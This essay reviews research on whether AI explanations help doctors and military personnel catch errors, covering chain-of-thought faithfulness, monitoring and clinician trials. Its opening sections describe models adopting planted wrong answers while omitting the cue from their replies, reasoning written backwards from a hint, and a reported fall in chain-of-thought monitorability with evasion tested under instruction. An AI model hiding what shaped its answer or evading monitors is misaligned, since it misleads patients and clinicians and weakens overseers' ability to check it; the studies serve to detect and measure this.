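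Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) give that example in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* and report a much larger test, with 8,627 medical questions and three models. They added either a made-up clinical claim that supported a wrong answer or a bare assertion that the wrong answer was correct. The assertion was more effective on every model. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three, chose the wrong answer 21% of the time after the made-up claim and 49% of the time after the assertion. Attributing the assertion to an authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing that answer by 71 percentage points, while attributing it to the patient raised the rate by only four points.

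The researchers then checked 1,153 of the questions for mentions of the false cue. For the two models whose full reasoning they could read, 81–98% of the chains of thought mentioned it. Only 7–27% of the replies, which are all that a user normally sees, mentioned the bare assertion, depending on the model. When GPT-5.4's reply did not mention the assertion, the model had adopted the wrong answer 61% of the time. Young found a similar gap with a rough keyword search, in which about 88% of chains mentioned the hint but only 29% of replies did.

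Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that the companies behind the leading commercial models withhold the full chain of thought. They used a separate language model to look for corrupted answers. With a list of warning signs and one open model's full reasoning, it caught 78% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean answers. With replies alone, it caught at most 32%. The 78% figure may be too high, because the researchers drew up the warning signs from the same data. Still, a hospital that wants to audit a model's reasoning has good reason to ask the vendor for all of it.

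Access to the full reasoning may become less useful. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought can be monitored, according to the model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (September 2026). But OpenAI said its findings about evasion came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring.

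### Deleting or changing the steps

Other tests check whether the answer depends on the written steps. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short at different points, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those people owned at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6% and chose a wrong option, which shows that its answer to this problem depended on the written steps.

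Lanham and colleagues found that written reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. The model could apparently answer most of the science questions without writing anything down. The same may be true of medical questions that mainly test recall, though the study did not include a purely medical set.

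Afolabi and colleagues asked each model to answer medical questions and quote the words in the question that supported each step. They then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about one deletion in ten changed the answer. They take this as a sign that the explanations were often unfaithful, but it is weak evidence. In one question, about a boy with silver hair, a deletion removed the words "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said that he had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections. Even without that sentence, a good doctor could make the diagnosis from his hair and blood cells. When several findings support a diagnosis, a model that reasons soundly should often reach the same answer without one of them.

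They also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. But ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers, and all three models became slightly less accurate overall.

Barez and colleagues note two general difficulties. A model may have several routes to the same answer, so when a tester blocks one, the model uses another. The edited reasoning may also be unlike anything the model would write, so a changed answer could mean only that the strange text disrupted the model. Some tests also leave out wrong answers, the cases that would worry a doctor most. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which corrupts steps at different positions, uses only reasoning that led to correct answers.

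Linzmayer and Elhadad combined the two kinds of test. They took 40 chains of thought in which a small open model had reached the planted answer without mentioning the cue. They cut each chain at various points, pasted the first part under the same question without the cue, and let the model finish. The more of the chain they pasted, the more often the model gave the planted answer. To give it half the time, the model typically needed about a third of the chain if the original cue was a made-up clinical claim, and about 70% if it was a bare assertion.

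The written steps therefore helped cause the answer even though they hid what had shaped them. A deletion test alone could have made these chains look faithful. But the sample was small. The researchers also had no ordinary chains for comparison, so the later effect of the bare assertion may only reflect how late the model usually settles on an answer.

### Checking the reasons against the evidence

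The best defence of written reasons is that they can be useful even if they are not the model's real reasons, provided the reader can check them. Suppose a model lists a boy's silver hair, light skin and unusual blood cells as reasons to diagnose Chediak-Higashi syndrome. His doctor can examine him, look at the blood film and consult a textbook. If they all support the diagnosis, she has a justification for it, however the model arrived at it. An officer could likewise open the drone images and intercepted messages that a model cites, if he has clearance to see them.

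The reasoning for leukocyte adhesion deficiency would also pass a sentence-by-sentence check, because its fault is that it does not account for the silver hair. To notice this, the doctor has to read the record herself and know that the hair matters. That takes time, which the model was supposed to save, and expertise, which a patient using the same model usually lacks. When Afolabi and colleagues tested the three models on 30 patients' questions, five physicians saw clear differences in the medical accuracy of the answers, while ten laypeople rated all three models favourably, with little difference between them.

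The reader also needs sources that exist and support the claims. *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* found that an early version of ChatGPT often failed to provide them. More recently, *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reported that models cite articles that do not exist, attribute claims to the wrong source, and often give no references unless the user asks.

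Many systems now retrieve documents before they answer, but a real document may still not support the sentence that cites it. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) presents a test that splits a model's answer into separate medical statements and compares each one with the text of the cited source. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* uses a similar check to correct a model's answers. It warns that models' citations are often inaccurate and that answers based on retrieved documents can still contain false statements. Automatic checks like these could save doctors time, but they can also make mistakes, and they don't examine what an answer leaves out.

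In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, physicians described checking references, rereading answers, relying on intuition and asking the model further questions. Checking the references gave them a sense of security, which is justified if they find the relevant passage in the source, but not if they only see that the answer has references. Asking the model further questions is a poor substitute for reading the source, because models abandoned many correct diagnoses when researchers asked "Are you sure?"

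### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can check its written reasoning against them. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and wrote out several steps that ended in 4. The researchers traced its calculations and found that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. Anyone reading the steps would have thought that the model had calculated 0.8 first and then got 4 from it.

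This is stronger evidence than a missing mention, because it shows what the model did instead. But the detailed methods are hard to apply to large models and long answers, and the methods that need less computation show only rough patterns or correlations. When researchers alter part of a network to test its role, they may also change more than they intended. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) translated a medical model's internal activity into text and found signs of manipulation that were not visible in its answers. The results varied between models and conditions, and the text may partly reflect information already in the translating program.

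These methods require access to a model's internal calculations. Developers have that access and can use the methods to investigate suspicious answers, as can a hospital or an armed force that runs an openly available model on its own computers. A doctor who consults a commercial model through a website does not have it.

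## Experiments with clinicians

To find out whether a model's explanations help doctors, researchers have to compare doctors' decisions without the model, with its output alone, and with both its output and an explanation. They also have to include cases in which the model is wrong, because an explanation that merely persuades doctors will look helpful whenever the model is right.

A useful explanation would make doctors accept more of a program's correct answers and fewer of its wrong ones, but their average accuracy over all cases cannot show whether it did. Suppose a program answers yes-or-no questions and is right in 80% of the cases that researchers choose. Doctors who see only its output accept 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so they are right in 78% of cases. An explanation makes them more willing to accept any answer, so they accept 90% of the correct answers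 and 40% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy rises to 84%, although they catch fewer of the program's mistakes. If the program had been right in only half the cases, the same explanation would have left their accuracy unchanged at 75%.

Many studies omit a necessary experimental condition. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* gave participants only correct advice, to keep the study short, and acknowledges that wrong advice might have impaired their performance. Other studies never show clinicians the program's output without an explanation, so readers cannot tell whether the program or the explanation made the difference.

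Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of programs that analyse medical images. They rated only eight as having a low risk of bias, and in one of those the 118 participants were not experts. Of the 51 studies, 33 had ten clinicians or fewer. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Explanations helped in two of the six, did harm in two, had no effect in one and gave mixed results in one.

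The review also reports that 23 of the 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions found a positive effect. This figure probably exaggerates what explanations contribute. In one of the review's examples, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans three times. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the program's output, and 88.5% with both the output and heat maps. The output accounted for most of the gain, and the additional gain from the heat maps was not statistically significant. Of the changes that the neurosurgeons made to their decisions after seeing the heat maps, 31% were wrong.

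### Heat maps from a biased model

The most informative experiment is probably by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

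The clinicians assessed two patients without help and six with a model's predictions. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six patients, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three. Without help, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

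| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. For a patient who did not have pneumonia, the model's heat map highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, although anyone who understood the map could have seen that the model was relying on the wrong area.

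With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heat maps may have helped a little. They are unlikely to have undone most of the clinicians' 11.3-point loss, and even a 7.2-point gain would fall well short of reversing it fully. There is also no sign that the maps made the bad predictions more convincing on average.

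Jabbour thinks clinicians have difficulty because they must understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A doctor may see yellow patches over the collarbones without realising that the model has estimated the patient's age. This is discouraging for regulators who hope that doctors will catch errors by reviewing an explanation. The experiment tested only heat maps, so it does not show whether the plain-language documentation that FDA recommends would work better.

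Ud Din and colleagues report a similar result from an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heat maps, with or without numerical attributes, did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so the failure cannot be explained by existing methods producing unfaithful explanations.

Explanations may also add little when doctors choose a treatment. In 2023, Myura Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe doses of two drugs for a series of patients. Depending on the patient, the doctors saw no advice, what other doctors had prescribed, a program's suggestion, or the suggestion with feature scores. The program's suggestion strongly influenced their doses, but adding feature scores did not increase its influence. Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate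 with how much the explanations affected their prescriptions. The experiment did not measure whether the doctors chose better doses.

### Where explanations raised accuracy

In some experiments, explanations made clinicians more accurate. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw only a program's output had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.1%, compared with 83.8% for those who also saw explanations. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the explanations seem to have helped by preventing false alarms. Balanced accuracy does not show how the radiologists responded when the program was wrong.

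Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested a program that explains its output in terms dermatologists already use. It names a visual characteristic of melanoma or of an ordinary mole and marks where on the lesion it found that characteristic. Each of 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, with the program's output alone, and later diagnosed the same images with the explanation added.

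Their average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant difference. But only 34 of the dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Among the 25 who used a dedicated eye tracker instead of a webcam, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, which was not significant in such a small group.

Everyone saw the explanations on the second viewing, so a second look at the same lesion could account for some of the gain. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. But a dermatologist could benefit from practice with the task even if she remembered none of the images. A better design would have given half the dermatologists the explanations first.

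The explanations may also have worked partly by making the dermatologists agree with the program more often. In the 753 diagnoses used for the eye-tracking analysis, they disagreed with it 109 times when they saw the output alone and 95 times when they also saw the explanation. More agreement is good if the program is usually right, as this one was, but dangerous if the program becomes less accurate after a hospital buys it.

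An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found that explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and trust but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the newer program was more accurate, the dermatologists had fewer other questions to answer, and they saw only the explanation with the program's highest confidence. The earlier program showed all of its explanations, including low-confidence ones.

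The type of explanation can also matter. In 2024, Drew Prinster and colleagues gave 220 physicians, most of them radiologists, chest X-rays with advice from a simulated program. Some explanations marked the relevant part of the X-ray, and others showed a similar past case. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with the marked regions and 85.3% with the past cases. When it was wrong, they were right only 23.6% of the time with the marked regions and 26.1% with the past cases. Physicians also accepted the advice faster with the marked regions, whether or not it was correct. Neither type of explanation gave much protection against bad advice, but the study compared them only with each other, so it cannot show that either was better than no explanation.

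### More detail and faulty detail

In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) tested whether fuller explanations help more. They asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone, then with suggestions from a program that was 81% accurate. In later rounds the researchers added probabilities for the three classes, then the estimated location of any tumour, and finally areas of high and low confidence around it.

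Clinicians were more accurate with each of the four versions of the program than without it. With suggestions alone, they were right about 74% of the time. Adding probabilities made almost no difference. When the researchers added the tumour's location, accuracy fell by about seven percentage points and stayed about that low in the final round. Trust did not differ significantly between versions, but clinicians found the most detailed version harder to understand than the simplest and took longer to decide.

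Ud Din and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that more complex explanations can make clinicians accept wrong outputs. The data do not clearly support this, because clinicians agreed with the program less in the most detailed version than in the simplest. Since the program was more accurate than the clinicians, some may have rejected good advice. They all saw the versions in the same order, so tiredness could also have contributed. The tumour's location came from a separate network, so it did not explain the classification.

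In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the explanation is bad. Eight clinicians recommended insulin doses for 40 hospital patients, first alone, then with a program's recommended dose, and then with both the dose and a list of the factors behind it. At least a week passed between rounds. The researchers compared the clinicians' doses with those of three specialists.

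| | Alone | Program's dose | Dose with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the specialists' dose (units) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Clinicians' confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The improvement from the second column to the third was not significant for the size of the dose. Clinicians with one to three years' experience were significantly more accurate with both the dose and the explanation than when working alone. The more experienced group became more confident but not significantly more accurate.

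In ten other trials, the researchers kept the program's dose but, without telling the clinicians, shuffled the explanation so that it made no medical sense. The benefit shrank or reversed, and the junior clinicians did worst. A bad explanation may therefore do harm even when the recommendation is unchanged. However, the researchers' measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the change could have been in the clinicians' confidence.

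He and colleagues had also adjusted their explanation method to agree with medical knowledge, which carries the less obvious danger that it can hide a model's faults. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had been halved the day before and his blood sugar had then risen. The original method indicated that this combination had lowered the model's recommended dose. Doctors considered that wrong, and the adjusted method indicated that it had raised the dose, although the model itself had not changed. If the original explanation was faithful to the model, the adjustment hid a fault that a doctor would have wanted to know about. If not, the adjustment may have corrected the explanation. Agreement with doctors' expectations does not show whether the original explanation was faithful.

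### Trust, confidence and the white box paradox

Explanations often increase clinicians' trust, but not always. The systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with greater trust, two found little or no effect and one was inconclusive. In one of the four, researchers asked 295 physicians in Taiwan whether explanations increased their trust, which is weaker evidence than observing how they use a program's advice.

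Clinicians may also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists saw six kinds of output from a program and often overestimated their understanding. Doctors could therefore tell their hospital that an explanation is clear when they have misread it.

Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated trust from accuracy unusually clearly in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*. They asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose lung diseases with a conversational program that explained each diagnosis through a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The researchers made the program wrong more often in some rounds than in others.

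The format had no significant effect on accuracy, which ranged only from 95.5% to 97.3%. Trust varied much more, with highlighted text scoring 4.17 on a five-point scale and the table 3.02, although doctors finished slightly sooner with the table. One reason doctors gave for preferring highlighted text was that it was the most familiar format. By Jacovi and Miller's definition, the extra trust in it was unwarranted, because the program was no better when it used that format.

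The doctors did notice real differences in reliability, rating their trust in the more reliable version at 4.66 and in the less reliable one at 2.72. So at least part of their trust was warranted, but it came from seeing how often the program was right. The experiment had no condition without an explanation. With three options to choose from and accuracy above 95%, there was also little room for any explanation format to help.

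Explanations can also lower trust, sometimes rightly. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists who had used three types of explanation for a program that estimates how far a cancer has spread. One type let them check individual lesions. It raised their confidence when it matched what they saw in the scan and lowered it when it exposed an error, which is how one would want a careful doctor to respond. A second type often undermined their trust because they found it too abstract, but that reaction is little evidence of whether the program was right.

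A similar problem arose in a prostate MRI study that Ud Din and colleagues summarise. Ten radiologists lost trust in a program because its feature attributions pointed to the wrong places. Their wariness was justified if the attributions accurately reflected how the model worked, but otherwise the explanation method had made them distrust a model that might have been sound.

Federico Cabitza and colleagues use the term "white box paradox" for cases in which making a program explainable has no effect on doctors' decisions or makes them worse. The worrying case is an explanation that makes wrong advice more persuasive. For example, a doctor who doubts a program's diagnosis of pneumonia might accept it after the program highlights part of one lung, even though the highlighting is not evidence of infection.

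The evidence that explanations fail to prevent errors is much stronger than the evidence that they cause them. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which explanations increased clinicians' confidence in wrong predictions as well as correct ones, but it had only six participants. The clinicians in Pavia accepted most of the wrong predictions they saw, but no comparison group saw those predictions without explanations. In Jabbour and colleagues' much larger experiment, heat maps did not make the biased predictions more harmful on average. These results do not justify concluding that explanations generally mislead doctors, or relying on explanations as a safeguard.

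### Why clinicians miss the errors

One likely reason is that checking takes effort. A doctor comparing a heat map with an X-ray has to interpret both, and doing this properly may mean the program saves no time. In Chu and colleagues' experiment, doctors took about 102 seconds per case with the less reliable program and 88 with the more reliable one, perhaps because they checked the less reliable program's advice more carefully.

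Clinicians also seem to check most closely when they disagree with the program. Chanda and colleagues counted how often dermatologists' eyes came to rest on part of the screen. With explanations, the average was 16.7 times when the dermatologist and the program agreed and 22.7 when they disagreed. The pattern was similar without explanations. Mistakes that the dermatologist and the program share therefore get the least attention, although focusing on disagreements is a sensible use of limited time. In another eye-tracking study, which Ud Din and colleagues cite, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the program's advice was unsafe.

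Less experienced doctors have more to gain from good advice, as the junior clinicians in the insulin study did. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* makes the same point about physicians who do not specialise in reading X-rays. But doctors need to know what a sound explanation looks like to reject a bad one, which may be why the shuffled explanations hurt the juniors most. However, Chanda and colleagues found no relation between dermatologists' years of experience and how much the explanations helped them.

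As Kempt and Nagel acknowledge, a doctor who sees the program's diagnosis before making her own might fit hers to it, and an explanation could make this easier by pointing to signs that support the program's. If so, the obvious remedy is to make her decide before she sees the output.

### Remedies for overreliance

In studies of 12 radiologists reading knee scans and 44 people reading heart traces, Cabitza and colleagues found that participants were less accurate when they gave their own answer first than when they saw the program's advice first. People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, even when the program is right. If so, deciding first could reduce overreliance and still lower accuracy, as happened when people judging hotel reviews stuck to their own answers.

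Research outside medicine gives some support for making people think before they rely on a program. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 laypeople to make decisions about the nutritional content of meals. They tested several ways of prompting this thought, including having people decide before they saw the program's advice. Together these methods reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A hospital that chose software by how much doctors liked it might well reject the designs that best reduce overreliance.

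Another proposed remedy is to show how uncertain the program is, so that a doctor checks a diagnosis with a probability of 55% more carefully than one with 95%. In the breast-imaging experiment, showing probabilities did not improve accuracy, and it made clinicians think the program was less accurate than before. The probabilities would help only if they were well calibrated and low on the cases that the program got wrong. A biased model, like the one that diagnosed pneumonia from age, can give a wrong diagnosis a high probability.

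Ud Din and colleagues think the most promising designs make doctors compare alternatives. They describe a "judicial" design, in which the program presents evidence for and against a diagnosis. Ten clinicians were more accurate with this design than with an ordinary prediction, and better at judging when to trust the program. In a "frictional" design, the program shows similar past cases instead of highlighting parts of the image. The accuracy of 16 clinicians rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with this design, and the specialists gained most.

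Both designs give the doctor something to reason about. A summary of the evidence against pneumonia might have made her notice that the patient's lungs were clear. But the studies are small, and a gain of two percentage points is no larger than some of the gains from ordinary explanations. In Prinster's experiment, showing physicians past cases also did not protect them from wrong advice. Before a hospital could rely on the new designs, researchers would need to test them on several hundred clinicians with deliberately biased models, as Jabbour and colleagues did with heat maps.

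Another possibility is to explain outputs in clinical terms. In the prostate studies, seven radiologists who used an interactive program based on clinical concepts understood and trusted it more and scored lesions more accurately. Feature attributions had not helped radiologists doing similar work, but the studies differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Chanda and colleagues' result fits this idea, since their program used dermatologists' vocabulary.

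### What written cases leave out

Nearly all of these experiments used stored images or written cases (vignettes), which let researchers show every clinician the same patient and decide in advance when the program would be wrong. Deliberately giving biased predictions to doctors treating real patients would be unethical. But the results depend on the mix of cases the researchers chose.

In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, half of the predictions came from biased models. By a rough calculation from their averages, without heat maps, the standard model's benefit of 2.9 points would cancel out the biased model's harm of 11.3 points if about 20% of predictions were biased. With heat maps, the two would balance at about 33%. The difference between these percentages is too uncertain to support a case for heat maps, but a program could clearly help doctors in one hospital and harm them in another.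 Vignette studies cannot measure how many of a particular hospital's patients the model will misjudge.

The mix of diseases is also artificial. Half of the dermatologists' images were melanomas, and doctors had judged every lesion suspicious enough to biopsy. In a clinic, most lesions are plainly harmless. A dermatologist there would also know the patient's history and could ask whether the lesion had changed.

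Clinicians may behave differently in an experiment than with real patients. Some will take less care because nobody can be hurt, while others may take more because they know researchers are watching. Viewing conditions can also matter. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, participants used their own devices and could not return to an earlier image until the end of an examination. Their accuracy was lower than the researchers had expected. A program can influence people more when they cannot see the image properly.

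In a hospital, a doctor faced with a doubtful prediction of pneumonia can also examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, which a vignette does not allow. These options might protect patients from a bad prediction better than any explanation would, or a busy doctor might not use them. An experiment in which doctors only give a diagnosis cannot show which is true.

The experiments are also short. A clinician who uses a program for a year may learn that it often fails on elderly patients, if she finds out what happened to them. She may also stop reading the explanations, or lose the skill she needs to check them. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that had followed clinicians long enough to observe any of these changes, and none that had measured whether explanations made patients healthier.

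## Experiments and surveys on military decisions

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to test explanations on users before most of these clinical experiments took place. It formulated its explainable AI programme in 2015, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe the goal as systems that users can understand and "appropriately" trust. By that standard, an explanation that only raised trust would not be a success.

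According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), the programme expected explanations to improve users' knowledge of a system and their performance with it, and appropriate trust to follow. Researchers would measure the system's performance both alone and with a user, to detect whether adding explanations had made the system less capable. For example, a drone that gives explanations might be slower than one that does not, but more likely to succeed. Like average accuracy in the clinical studies, joint performance can rise even if users catch fewer of the system's mistakes. The programme's framework also suggested tasks in which users decide which jobs to give the AI, which would better test whether they know its limits.

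*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a programme update, lists six questions that users have for an AI system. The first two are why it did one thing and not another, the next three are when it succeeds, when it fails and when to trust it, and the last is how to correct an error. A faithful explanation of a single output can answer the first two, but test results usually answer the next three better. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) cites Adamson's criticism that the programme assumed researchers could show how AI decisions might be explained. The tests of heat maps and feature scores give good reason to question that assumption.

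### Following random advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied how readily people follow worthless advice from a machine. The participants were 135 undergraduates in a laboratory experiment and 423 American adults in an online one, rather than soldiers.

In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each. Each photograph was marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that it disagreed in half of the rounds regardless of who was right.

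| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants' first answers were usually right, so the robot was usually wrong when it randomly disagreed, and following it made them less accurate. When the robot agreed and they kept their answer, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

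Participants had some reason to change their answers. Those who did so had rated their confidence at only about 50 out of 100, and online participants thought the robot was better at the task than they were. Deferring to it would have been sensible if it had been better. But they wrongly assumed that it was competent, and they had little chance to discover otherwise because nobody told them which answers were correct.

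The robot's appearance had little effect on how often online participants reversed their answers. They did so in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid and 65.1% with a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. This makes the result somewhat more relevant to targeting software, which does not look human. But the study did not test explanations, and it had no human adviser, so it cannot show that people defer to machines more than to colleagues. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not model how armed forces identify targets. Participants could not look at the marked photograph again, whereas an officer can often re-examine the evidence.

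Participants were less willing to reverse an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that bad advice to harm people may be less persuasive than bad advice to spare them. That would be somewhat reassuring, though participants in both experiments reversed most of the answers the robot disputed.

### Experience with AI and military training

People can also reject good advice from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Both errors can be fatal. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification failed, contributing to three deaths. An established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the accidents more likely.

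It can be hard to tell whether people trusted a system too much or too little. Wood blames the USS Vincennes disaster partly on overconfidence in the ship's combat system. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe it as algorithm aversion. In their account, the system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output.

Horowitz and Kahn tested how experience with AI affects reliance. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify pictures of aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each picture, and some of the aircraft's features were hidden. An adviser then gave its own answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively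 tested and trained or still undergoing testing. They decided at random whether the advice was correct. (In some rounds, for comparison, there was no advice.)

Horowitz and Kahn also scored participants on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. With other factors held constant, people with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and 16% for those with the highest. The researchers conclude that people who know nothing about AI tend to distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know more rely on it about as much as they should.

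The last part of this conclusion goes beyond the data. The curve counts every change of answer, whether or not the advice was right, so it cannot show that the most knowledgeable people relied on AI appropriately. They may just have been more stubborn. The participants also had good reason to want help, since in untimed practice rounds they had correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of five aircraft, which is hardly better than guessing. The sample also contained few experts, as only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

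In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the original study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers much less often. They were nearly twice as likely to change them for a well-tested adviser as for one still being tested, but whether the adviser was human made little difference. The young civilians hardly distinguished between the advisers.

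Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. They think military education may be the reason, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft compared with 52% for the civilians, so they needed advice less. The civilians had taken part in 2022, before many people had much experience with AI tools. Either difference could account for some of the result.

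The effect of the adviser's description matters for the debate about documentation, because a sentence about testing is a very short datasheet. The cadets paid attention to it, which would usually be sensible in practice. In the experiment, though, the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other one, because the researchers had made both right or wrong at random. The cadets were responding to the description, so a contractor's false claim about testing might have influenced them just as much.

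### What officers say they trust

Surveys of serving officers cover more senior people, but they measure attitudes instead of performance. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about using AI in strategic decisions, such as those in an escalating crisis. It was a conjoint survey, in which respondents judge hypothetical systems whose features vary at random. Researchers can then compare many judgements to estimate how much each feature affects trust.

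The officers trusted AI more when it was precise, served non-lethal purposes, left people some control and was subject to international oversight. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko's summary of these findings does not mention explanations, so it does not show how officers would rank explainability against precision, oversight or lives saved.

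In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) drew similar conclusions about fighting alongside AI in a hypothetical war with a near-equal enemy. Officers were sceptical of such partnerships, and their trust depended on a machine's technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulation. The version published by the Modern War Institute reports over 800 judgements, but from fewer than a hundred officers, who each received nine scenarios. That is a small group from which to generalise about the American officer corps, let alone other armed forces.

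Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve technologies they do not trust. Officers who express healthy scepticism about a system in a survey could therefore still authorise its use.

### Changing the explanation

Experiments that vary the explanation and recruit military participants appear to be rare. One example is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in which Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, as reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Adding "explainable AI" features reduced this aversion and led participants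 to evaluate the system's recommendations more thoughtfully.

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, and that more detailed information eliminated this gap. He found no evidence of automation bias and argues that legal scholars have too often assumed it without testing for it. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

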